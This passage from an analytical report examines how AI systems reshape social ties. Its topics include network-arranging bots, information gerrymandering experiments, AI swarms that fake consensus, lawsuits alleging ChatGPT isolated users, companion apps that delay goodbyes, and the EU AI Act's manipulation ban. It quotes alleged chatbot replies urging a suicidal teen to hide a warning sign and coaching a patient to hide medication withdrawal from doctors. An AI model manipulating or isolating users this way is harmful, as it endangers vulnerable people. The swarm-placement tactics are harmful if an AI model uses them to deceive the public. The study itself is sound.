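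Introducing people to cooperators failed for the bots but helped for the planner. The bots that made only introductions never helped a cooperator get away from a defector, so defectors could collect more and more people to exploit. The planner kept defectors' neighbourhoods small and became stricter over time. Comparisons between the two projects are less reliable than those within each, because the games differed in length and in how players received their offers. When defectors were separated from cooperators, cooperation rose to 79.4 percent in one project and slipped to 61.2 percent in the other.

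### Six of eight see purple ahead

Links can also carry information about what other people intend to do. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues studied this with a voting game in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019). Twelve players belong to a purple party and twelve to a yellow one. If more than 60 percent vote for the same party, its members receive 2 each and the other party's members receive 0.5 each. If neither party does this well, the game ends in deadlock and nobody receives anything. Players have four minutes, during which they can change their vote as often as they like and see a running poll of the few players they can observe. They know the poll covers only some of the voters.

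Information gerrymandering means arranging who sees whom so that one party's votes sway more people than the other's. In an example with four purple and four yellow voters, each voter sees four others and is seen by four others.

| Voters | What they see | Counting their own vote | Who seems to be ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four purple | 2 purple, 2 yellow | 3 purple, 2 yellow | Purple |
| Two yellow | 3 purple, 1 yellow | 3 purple, 2 yellow | Purple |
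| Two other yellow | 1 purple, 3 yellow | 1 purple, 4 yellow | Yellow |

The two parties have equal support, but six of the eight voters see purple ahead. Nobody has lied to them, and every voter has an audience of the same size. Yellow has wasted its audience on two of its own members, who needed no convincing and see only yellow allies apart from one opponent.

Producing this result takes very few changes. If everyone saw two purple and two yellow voters, each would see their own side ahead by three to two, counting themselves, and the eight would be evenly divided. To produce the table from there, an arranger has to replace only one of the four people each yellow voter sees. This changes four of the 32 sightings and leaves what the purple voters see unchanged.

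Suppose the two yellow voters who see purple ahead would rather back the winner than risk a deadlock. They switch, and purple wins six to two. They reason well, but the voting intentions they see don't represent the whole group, just as the rewards the adversary arranged for the two squares were misleading. Telling both voters how the others intend to vote would correct the mistake.

Telling only one of them would not help much. If the other still switches, purple gets five of the eight votes, or 62.5 percent, and wins whatever the informed voter does. Her party loses because of someone else's false impression, even though she understands the situation. In a group decision, then, an arranger can change one person's circumstances by changing what another believes.

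### What happened in the voting experiments

Stewart and colleagues ran the game with 2,520 people. They scored each player by the party membership of the people she saw. If more than half belonged to her own party, her score was that share. If less than half did, her score was minus the other party's share. An even split scored zero. The difference between the two parties' average scores predicted which party would gain.

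| How the researchers arranged who saw whom | Average vote share | Games that reached a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saw equal numbers from both parties | About half each | 55 percent |
| One party had the better arrangement | 57 percent for that party | 45 percent |
| One party had six well-placed bots | 53 percent for that party | 18 percent |
| Players on both sides saw mostly their own party | About half each | 15 percent |
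| Both parties had well-placed bots | About half each | 0 percent |

The bots always showed the same voting intention, whatever the polls said. The party with the better arrangement of human players won significantly more games than its opponent. The party with the bots gained votes, but the experiment could not establish that it also won more often. The researchers designed these networks themselves rather than having an algorithm choose them, so the study shows what such an arrangement can do but not how well an AI system would find one.

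A party that suffers from information gerrymandering can protect itself by having its members see more of one another. If both parties do so, neither has an advantage, but far fewer games reach a decision. Grouping similar players together helped cooperators in the game with payments but caused deadlock in the voting game. Shirado and Christakis cite the voting study when they warn that bots like theirs might increase group-think.

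Stewart and colleagues also simulated much larger networks, and in some of them the arrangement shifted the vote by as much as 40 percent, and a party half the size of its rival could win a majority. They looked for lopsided networks in real politics, using records of which legislators sponsored bills together and of who read or mentioned whom online. They found significant differences between governing and non-governing parties in six of eight European legislative chambers. In American online discussion, the arrangement favoured Republicans in the 2004 and 2010 data and Democrats in 2016. But sponsoring a bill together is only a rough sign of influence, and a lopsided network doesn't prove that anyone designed it or that it decided a vote.

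Such networks can arise without a designer. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* connects the voting experiments with earlier research on majority illusions, in which many people see a majority around them that does not exist in the whole network. That research found these illusions most common where people with many links tend to connect to people with few. The paper also reports that checking whether some distribution of opinions could put more than half of a network's members under such an illusion belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. Someone arranging a network to mislead a few undecided voters does not have to solve that problem.

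### Neighbours who do not exist

Manipulators who cannot change how real people are connected can add fake people instead. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy article that appeared in *Science* in 2026, defines such a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions as they go, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

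The main danger they describe is "synthetic consensus", in which agents fake endorsement on the scale of a population by joining many separate communities, adopting the slang and concerns of each, and expressing the same view in different words. Users may also take this apparent agreement as a sign of what their peers find acceptable, and it removes the independence that makes a crowd's combined judgement valuable. A swarm could also map a network first and then place its agents where they would sway the most people, much as Stewart and colleagues placed their bots.

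Most of this is a forecast, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. They call the routes from swarms to political harm "conditional claims that may materialize", depending on how platforms rank posts and what their owners earn from them. The evidence they cite covers parts of the process, but none of it shows a swarm, as they define it, changing what a community thinks. Language models have changed people's deeply held beliefs in laboratory studies. Fabricated news outlets and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) already feature in political debate. The Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin group of websites, has copied articles across hundreds of addresses that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' software will collect them as training data.

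The best-documented large influence operation that Schroeder and colleagues discuss took place in 2016, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used accounts run by people to spread political messages on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that relying on human staff limited how fast it could learn from its failures. AI agents would remove that limit, but the 2016 data can't show whether faster learning would have produced an effect.

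Synthetic consensus acts on people's beliefs, but Schroeder and colleagues also predict coordinated harassment, which would change the target's circumstances. Thousands of invented people could abuse a journalist or an academic and the people close to them, adjusting the abuse to how the target reacts. The target might leave public life before anyone established that the critics were artificial. Knowing sooner would spare her the belief that thousands of people hate her, but it would not stop the messages.

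Schroeder and colleagues propose defences that mostly look for coordination and don't assess the content of posts, so nobody has to rule on what is true. Platforms could scan for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent and let users hide posts that probably come from a swarm. Each measure can harm real people. Genuine protest movements also post in bursts, software can mistake a person for a bot, and opponents can deliberately make that accusation falsely. Requiring proof of identity would deter bots but also expose dissidents who need to stay anonymous, so the researchers suggest letting verified people post without giving their names.

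### Power inside a relationship

The philosopher Seth Lazar has given the most developed account of the power that comes from standing between people, as bots, planners and platforms do. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) starts with what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the computer systems through which people deal with one another, such as social networks, search engines, dating apps and messaging services. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, their options, or their beliefs and desires, so his definition covers both direct persuasion and situational manipulation.

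Lazar distinguishes between extrinsic and intermediary power. Extrinsic power sets limits within which people deal with one another directly. A law against assault threatens a penalty, but two people who meet in the street can still hit each other. Intermediary power is power over the connection itself. In a virtual world it runs, Meta stopped users from groping one another's avatars by making it impossible to enter another avatar's personal space. This restriction doesn't depend on users obeying a rule. Lazar compares extrinsic power to the banks that guide a river and intermediary power to the bonds that hold the water's molecules together.

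Human go-betweens have always had some of this power. Lazar's example is Iago, who ruins Othello's marriage by controlling what passes between him and the people he trusts. A go-between like Iago can adapt to each person but can manage only a few relationships at once. Laws and languages shape millions of relationships, but they change slowly and nobody can adjust them person by person. Algorithmic intermediaries can adapt to each person across millions of relationships, and whoever controls one can change it in a day without anyone else's cooperation.

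The experiments are small models of three effects that Lazar distinguishes. First, a planner has power over the players, because their earnings depend on its recommendations. Second, it changes the power they have over one another, for instance by giving a cooperator the means to punish a defector. Third, the changes together create a new structure that none of the players chose, such as a tight core with defectors at its edge. The voting game similarly gives one party power over the other, although every voter has an audience of the same size.

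In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a comment on Lazar's lectures, Jørgensen (2023) agrees that this power needs justifying but thinks Lazar exaggerates how new it is. Some options, she argues, exist only because a social practice creates them, such as being married, standing for office or calling another user on a platform. Others, such as speaking or selling things, can be exercised in countless ways. Whoever controls the practice can remove an option of the first kind by not providing it. Banks in the United States did this to women, who could not hold credit in their own names until 1974. Speech is much harder to block. When Chinese censors filtered criticism of the government in 2022, protesters posted walls of text that repeated the words for "good" and "correct", and readers understood that this was criticism.

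Her distinction helps us judge how far the laboratory results generalize. A link in the cooperation game exists only inside the game, so a player who loses it has no other way to deal with that neighbour. Friends whom a platform stops showing to each other can still meet in person. Whoever arranges the connections has the most power over relationships that begin and continue on one platform, such as those between sellers and buyers in an online market, or between developers who know one another only through GitHub.

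Jørgensen also recommends starting from the people under the power and what they are owed, whereas Lazar starts from those who hold it. Her approach covers cases that his could miss: if a lopsided network leaves one party's supporters believing they are outnumbered, they have a complaint even if nobody built the network. When someone did build it, Lazar's approach is more useful because it identifies a person or company who could change it.

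### Agreeing to a link and agreeing to a network

Lazar holds that governing people is justified only if those who govern have good ends, follow fair procedures and have the right to govern. He gives three reasons. If nothing constrains the powerful, everyone else is at risk of wrongful interference. People who cannot hold a ruler to account are not the ruler's equals. A community is not governing itself if somebody else sets its terms. His example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its content decisions. He thinks the board's rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it lacks the authority to govern because the company created it unilaterally. He thinks that authority must come from the community, through democratic procedures.

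It would be absurd to require everyone who influences who talks to whom to give those people a vote. A host can seat two quarrelling guests at opposite ends of the table without asking anyone's permission. Lazar allows for this by accepting that some people properly have the final say within their own domain. The guests can also change places or go home, but someone who finds all her customers through a platform cannot leave without losing them. How much say people should have probably depends on how much they would lose by leaving and whether they could find the same people elsewhere.

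McKee and colleagues say that letting players refuse recommendations respects their autonomy. This freedom gives each player some control over her own links but little over the network. In the example with eight voters, an arranger could ask each of the four yellow voters to exchange one contact for another, and all four might reasonably agree, though none would have agreed to let purple win. In Shirado and Christakis's game, nobody seeks the agreement of a player whose neighbour drops her. She consented to a game with that rule, but a person whose real colleagues avoid her because an assistant advised them to has not agreed to any such rule.

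Openness is easier to achieve, and the cooperation experiments suggest that it need not stop the intervention from working. Shirado and Christakis ran extra groups in which players knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. The bots that helped people drop defectors still worked. This is close to a test of disclosure on real people, although the players were not necessarily told what the bots were trying to achieve. Knowing about the bots could not undo their influence because cutting off a defector really did change what defecting earned. The result also means that an arranger with this aim cannot claim that secrecy was necessary.

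Information gerrymandering would be much harder to carry out openly, since the yellow voters would discount a poll they knew someone had selected to discourage them. But telling people that their polls are incomplete is not enough, because the players in the voting game knew this and the arrangement still affected them. Showing each voter her own links would not help either, because each poll looks unremarkable on its own. Someone has to be able to inspect the whole network, which is a reason to favor independent audits of platforms over notices to their users.

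People also need to be able to challenge how a system has classified them. In the games, a defector is someone who kept her money in the last round, and the bots always identify defectors correctly. An assistant that advised people to distance themselves from "uncooperative" colleagues would have to guess who those were. It might pick someone who objects in meetings, or someone who went quiet while her father was in hospital. Shirado and Christakis note that they did not test the accuracy of the bots' information. A misclassified person would find it hard to correct the mistake, because she would notice only that people had stopped calling.

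Even accurate advice that raises cooperation may serve a bad purpose. In the experiments, everyone affected belongs to the group, so whatever makes the group richer looks like a gain. Companies that fix prices also cooperate, but at their customers' expense, and they do better by shutting out members who undercut the rest. The method that isolates a free rider would work equally well against an honest seller who refused to join the price-fixing.

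Lazar makes an exception for emergencies, in which power without accountability may be the only way to prevent something terrible. Otherwise, he thinks a good result does not excuse an arranger who could have met people's objections without unreasonable sacrifice. The eight voters are a hard test of this view, because even the losers gain under the payoffs in Stewart and colleagues' game. The vote might well have ended in a four-to-four deadlock without the gerrymandering, and nobody would have received anything. Instead, purple voters receive 2 each and yellow voters 0.5. An arranger could truthfully tell the yellow voters that they were better off, but they could answer that a coin toss would also have ended the deadlock and given them an even chance of receiving 2.

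## Chatbots accused of drawing users away from family and friends

An algorithm that runs a network can cut a link between two people directly, but a chatbot talking to one user has to get her to cut it. It might tell her that her friends don't really understand her, and she might stop answering their messages. After a few months, they might stop writing. She would then have fewer people to turn to, although the chatbot never contacted her friends and they may not know she uses it.

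This begins as direct persuasion and ends as a change in her social environment. Similarly, forged complaints may make Ruth cold to her future colleagues, who may then turn cold to her, but here no single lie is needed. Several families in the United States are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that something like this happened to a relative who used it. Researchers who measured how chatbots affect people's loneliness and social lives have found much less dramatic effects.

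### The Raine family's claim

Adam Raine, who lived in California with his parents and three siblings, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and "actively worked to displace" his ties to his family, even when he described feeling close to them.

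They quote two exchanges in support. In one, Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, and the chatbot replied that his brother might love him but had "only met the version of you you let him see". It added that it had seen everything and was still there. In the other, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. The chatbot asked him not to, and suggested making their conversation the first place where someone really saw him.

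The remark about his brother concerns how Adam saw another person, but the request to hide the sign matters more for his circumstances. If the quotation is fair, his family remained ready to help him but did not learn what they needed to know, and even a warm relationship can fail to protect someone from a danger that the other person cannot see.

The Raines blame the product's design for their son's attachment to it, citing its memory for personal details, humanlike manner, tendency to agree with him and constant availability. They say his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April.

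OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 court reply, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argues that he misused the product and broke its terms of service, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The company claims that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing.

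He had thousands of chats, so the 100 referrals and the exchanges his parents quote could both be real. The claim of isolation depends less on the number of referrals than on where they sent him and what the chatbot wrote next. A helpline number followed by an invitation to keep talking only to the chatbot would do little to involve his family.

The claim that Adam's cries for help were ignored is harder to assess. If true, he had lost some of his support before the chatbot could have taken it away. But the claim rests on what a distressed teenager told a chatbot. That does not establish that anyone ignored him, since he may have hinted at something his family did not recognise. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the chat logs OpenAI submitted are under seal.

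### Relatives, friends and doctors in the later suits

In November 2025, families and users filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that all the plaintiffs claim OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users.

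One of the suits concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) treats it as an example of how plaintiffs apply product liability law to AI. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT told them they were special* (2025) highlights the complaint's allegation that the chatbot told him he did not owe anyone his presence just because the calendar said it was his mother's birthday. His family argues that he was in a worsening mental state and needed the people the chatbot was excusing him from seeing, though the same words from a friend could be good advice for someone with a cruel mother.

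More extreme allegations concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, telling him that his friends were trying to kill him and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* also mentions his divorce and his struggle with alcohol, which may make it hard to establish how much the chatbot contributed.

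If the estate is right, Soelberg's case resembles the lie to Ruth about unpleasant colleagues. His mother had not turned against him, so the truth would have given him back a relationship that still existed. But the disclosure test assumes that a person can believe the truth when told, and someone with a delusion may be unable to. The test is therefore too optimistic when a chatbot has helped destroy a person's trust in everyone who might tell him the truth.

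In a suit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication, told her not to mention it at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that might have revealed it. Wan died in February 2026 after coming off the medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued. OpenAI had not yet answered in court. Hiding the withdrawal from her doctors would have isolated Wan from the people best placed to object to it, even if she lost no friends.

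### What the courts have decided

By late 2026, the reported rulings had not settled whether ChatGPT isolated anyone. California has assigned many of the suits, including the Raines', to one judge in San Francisco, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the order. Grouping the suits does not address whether the claims are true, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that the suit by Soelberg's estate could continue alongside a separate suit in state court over his mother's death, but that ruling also left the allegations unproven.

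An earlier case against Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, came closer to a decision. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed claims of defective design to go forward, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

Plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco judge in July to expect about two dozen suits to become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep users engaged and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Dependence is a different complaint from isolation, since a person can rely heavily on a chatbot and still see her friends every day. As of 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn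 whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

Even a judgment for the Raines would provide little evidence about ordinary users, because people sue after something terrible has happened and their lawyers choose the worst exchanges from thousands. To find out whether chatbots generally draw people away from others, researchers would have to study users who were not chosen because they came to harm.

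### A month with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues describe one of the largest trials so far, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The groups combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or whatever the user liked).

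On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less with other people. The drop in socialising may resemble a mild version of what the families allege, but the study can't show that the chatbot caused either change, because no group went without it. Exams, holidays or filling in the same questionnaire several times could also have moved the averages.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. This finding received the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence about cause because participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use might have kept people from their friends, or people whose friends had moved away might have had more time to talk to a chatbot. The random assignment supports causal claims only about differences between the groups. For example,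 personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, a comparison the larger trial lacked. They found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their dealings with family and friends more, but the researchers did not randomly assign that perception, so it may not have caused the difference.

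This is decent evidence that ten minutes a day does not quickly wreck an average person's social life, but poor evidence against rare, severe harm. If a chatbot seriously isolates one user in a thousand, a group of about 90 people has only a 9 percent chance of including even one such user, and the averages would barely move if it did. At that rate, a product with hundreds of millions of users would still seriously isolate hundreds of thousands of them. Three or four weeks is also short compared with the seven months between Adam Raine's first regular use of ChatGPT and his death.

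### Company for people who have little

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, can make people feel less lonely. In experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a week-long study, people again felt less lonely after their daily conversations. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. Because the researchers assigned people to the different activities at random, the companion probably caused the short-term relief.

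Some users also credit companions with improving their relationships with people. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. More said the app had encouraged their interactions with people than said it had replaced those interactions, and 30 said, without prompting, that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The respondents had kept using the app, so the survey probably missed people whom it had failed or harmed. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, so it would also be wrong to count only the users whose families went to court.

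A chatbot can reduce loneliness, which is a feeling, without reducing isolation, which is a lack of people. It may even increase isolation by making people feel less lonely, since loneliness is part of what makes them call a friend. The averages in the MIT trial are consistent with this idea, but equally consistent with others. For a widower who can't leave his flat, relief from loneliness may be all that is available, and he loses little by accepting it. A teenager who lives with three siblings has more to lose if he no longer feels lonely enough to seek them out.

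### Staying after goodbye

The evidence is clearer that some companion apps try to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined replies to 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. About four in ten replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user. Some complained that she was leaving too soon or suggested that the companion would suffer without her. Others hinted at something interesting she would miss, carried on as if she had not said goodbye, or described the character physically stopping her from leaving.

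The researchers then tested these replies on about 3,300 American adults, randomly assigning them to different farewells. The most effective tactics produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as an ordinary goodbye. The ratio is so large partly because people who receive an ordinary goodbye write almost nothing more. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept people in the conversation. The manipulative replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

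These experiments show that a chatbot's farewell can make someone stay a little longer, but not that she then misses dinner with her family, let alone stops seeing them. The tactics act on her feelings without changing her circumstances, so they are psychological manipulation with at most a small effect on her social environment. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, used none of the tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

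### Isolation as a means of control

Researchers who study domestic abuse have long known that a person can lose her freedom through many small acts. In *Coercive Control* (2007), the American sociologist Evan Stark argued that police and courts misunderstood abuse because they looked for separate assaults. Many of the women he worked with lived under constant intimidation, isolation and petty rules, with or without frequent violence. Stark regarded this pattern as an offence against liberty and compared it to kidnapping.

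An abuser might read his partner's messages, quarrel with her sister until the sister stops visiting, or sulk for days whenever she goes out. Each of these may look trivial to an outsider, but together they cut her off from the people who could tell her that his behaviour is not normal, lend her money or give her somewhere to sleep. They also leave him as her main source of approval, which makes it harder for her to do without him.

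Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative a crime in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of five years. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous, and it must have made the victim fear violence on at least two occasions or caused alarm or distress that substantially disrupted their daily life. The offender must have known, or ought to have known, that it would have this effect. The government's guidance lists isolating someone from friends and family among the behaviours the offence can involve.

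The families' accounts resemble coercive control in two respects. Each describes someone who heard less and less from people who might have disagreed with the chatbot, and who relied more on the chatbot as he relied less on other people. These changes can reinforce each other, because a user who has neglected his friends needs the chatbot more, and the time he spends with it makes him neglect them further.

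A chatbot differs greatly from an abusive partner, though. It cannot stand in the doorway, take the car keys or hit the user when she gets home, and grabbing her wrist in a role-play does not physically restrain her. She can delete the app without losing her home or fearing for her children. Section 76 could not apply to a chatbot in any case, since it deals with two people who are partners or relatives.

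Nobody has shown an aim to isolate users either. The Raines allege that ChatGPT displaced their son's relationships in pursuit of engagement, but a company can want someone to use its product more without wanting her to lose her friends. If OpenAI would have been just as satisfied with users who talked to ChatGPT and kept all their friends, it resembles the honest baker, whose competitor's losses are a side effect. If it had found that lonelier users stay longer and had trained its models accordingly, it would resemble the developer who opens a bakery to force a sale. Internal documents might show which comparison is closer, and the lawsuits may make some of them public.

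But the English offence doesn't require such an aim. A man who isolates his partner out of jealousy, without any plan, can still be guilty if he ought to have known how it was affecting her. Under an equivalent standard for companies, OpenAI's responsibility would depend mainly on what it knew or should have known about users like Adam Raine. The lack of a plan would make its conduct less like domination by an abuser, but would not excuse it.

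Users also become less free to leave as they grow more dependent. Someone who has let every other close relationship lapse can still delete the app, but she would lose her only confidant. She also depends on the company to keep the chatbot available. OpenAI had good reasons to withdraw GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026, but users who had grown attached to the model had no power to keep it. Unlike an abused woman, who is afraid that her partner won't let her go, a user may have more reason to fear that the company will withdraw the companion she relies on.

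### Deciding with fewer people around

Each message in these cases might have been easy to resist on its own. A user who reads that her brother doesn't really know her can dismiss the claim and go and talk to him. An objector could argue that if she was free to reject every message, she was free throughout, so the life she ended up with is her own.

But her ability to resist depended partly on the people she has lost. Suppose she used to discuss important decisions with four friends, and each had a 40 percent chance of spotting and objecting to a bad one. If they judged independently, the chance that at least one would object was 87 percent. With one friend left, it is 40 percent. A chatbot that usually agrees with her adds little to that chance, however many hours she spends with it. She may weigh the objections she hears as well as she ever did, but she hears fewer of them.

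She also has fewer options. If she decides to leave a job or a boyfriend, she may have nobody to stay with. Learning exactly how the chatbot influenced her will not reverse these losses. Her position is more hopeful than Ruth's in that nobody has told her friends anything false about her, and she can apologise to them herself. It is worse in that her friends have a real grievance, since she did stop answering, and she may no longer want them back if her preferences have adapted.

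The objector is right about the individual messages, but overlooks their cumulative effect on her life. She was probably responsible for cancelling dinner on any particular evening, and her autonomy that evening may have been intact. But the cancellations have added up and made her later decisions less independent. She never considered them as a whole, and might have rejected the overall pattern if she had.

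Some relatives are violent, and some friends are bad company, so a chatbot should not always encourage people to stay close to them. A woman living under coercive control may have nobody else she can safely ask, and a chatbot that told her to trust her husband would be helping him control her. Whether the chatbot tells her to leave someone matters less than whether she ends up with other people who can check its advice. Her sister, a refuge or a lawyer could do so if the chatbot helps her reach them, but she will have nobody to ask if it persuades her that only the chatbot understands her.

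## What EU law and AI evaluations count as manipulation

The EU's ban on some manipulative AI systems and a test of manipulation by Google DeepMind researchers both concentrate on the mind of the person being influenced. They therefore deal much better with the lie told to Ruth than with the messages that turned her future colleagues against her. The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Google DeepMind test was published in March 2026 and had more than 10,000 participants.

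### The four conditions of the ban

Article 5(1)(a) is the Act's main rule on manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break it down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
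3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

The February 2025 guidelines are the fullest official account of what the law's terms mean. They are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

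The second condition is broad. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly for anyone to notice, and deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Act doesn't define purposefully manipulative techniques, but the European Commission's guidelines describe them as techniques that are designed to control someone's behaviour, or objectively aim to, in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. Taken alone, that definition would cover turning group A against Ruth. The guidelines add that such techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or "situational factors that make individuals more susceptible to influence". This describes taking advantage of a situation, as when a salesman waits until a customer is tired, but doesn't clearly cover creating one.

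Despite the word "purposefully", the ban does not require a human to have intended the manipulation. A system may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rated it higher when it used them. If the manipulation is incidental, the provider is not covered by the ban if it took suitable precautions. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, therefore could not settle whether the ban applies by denying that they ordered the attack.

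The third condition is the main obstacle. Under the guidelines, people can make an informed decision only if they know the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour. Ruth knows all this once she has found out why the members of group A are cold to her. The ban applies only if the agent both changes her decision and impairs her ability to make an informed one, and here it has done only the first.

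Until Ruth finds out what the agent did, she lacks relevant information, so the ban might apply. It would stop applying to decisions she made after that, even though group A would be no friendlier. On this reading, the law protects her from being uninformed more than from the agent's interference.

The Act can arguably be read more widely. Its preamble includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, and the guidelines mention coercion alongside manipulation and deception. The guidelines also recommend looking to EU consumer law for inspiration, which prohibits aggressive selling as well as misleading selling. A trader can sell aggressively by harassing a customer into signing a contract, even without misinforming her.

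But Article 5(1)(a) itself refers only to informed decisions, and the guidelines call for a narrow interpretation of the prohibitions because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and lead to the highest fines. "Cannot resist" also fits a compulsion better than Ruth's situation, because she could choose group A but has a good reason not to.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal written before the Act was final, would have defined an informed decision as one made with comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and no manipulation. The last condition would help Ruth only if turning her colleagues against her already counted as manipulation, which is what the definition was supposed to decide.

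The harm must also be significant. The guidelines mainly discuss physical, psychological and financial harm. Under them, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing friends or the respect of colleagues is not a separate category, so it would have to damage the person's health or income to count. A provider might also blame the colleagues, because the guidelines exclude harm from external factors that a provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as a user becoming depressed because of events in their private life. That excuse should fail if the system caused those events, but somebody would have to prove that it did.

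### Harm to another person

The fourth condition can also cover influence through other people, because the person whose decision the AI distorts need not be the person harmed. The agent's false messages about Ruth led the members of group A to treat her coldly, which harmed her. The messages impaired the members' ability to make an informed decision, so if the harm to Ruth was serious enough, the ban could apply even though she was never deceived.

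This is an interpretation of the Act's wording, and this section cites no ruling to confirm it. It resembles Noggle's treatment of Smith and the water tower, where deceiving the policemen removes the admitting officer's options. The interpretation would not cover an agent that turned group A against Ruth by paying its members, or by telling them something true but private, because that agent would have misled nobody.

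The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) concluded that neither Article 5(1)(a) nor the separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people covered AI systems that generate images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. The report's reason was that such systems "do not manipulate children and victims to engage them in harmful behaviour".

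A fake nude can change how a whole school treats the girl it depicts without influencing any of her decisions. The Commission explained its conclusion in terms of the victims' behaviour and did not discuss whether the images might mislead viewers. Many viewers know the images are fake and share them anyway, so a ban based on deception would still miss much of the harm.

Legislators responded with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that the package bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. The EU addressed a harm that works largely through other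 people by naming it in a new rule, and did not change its definition of manipulation.

### Vulnerable people and social scores

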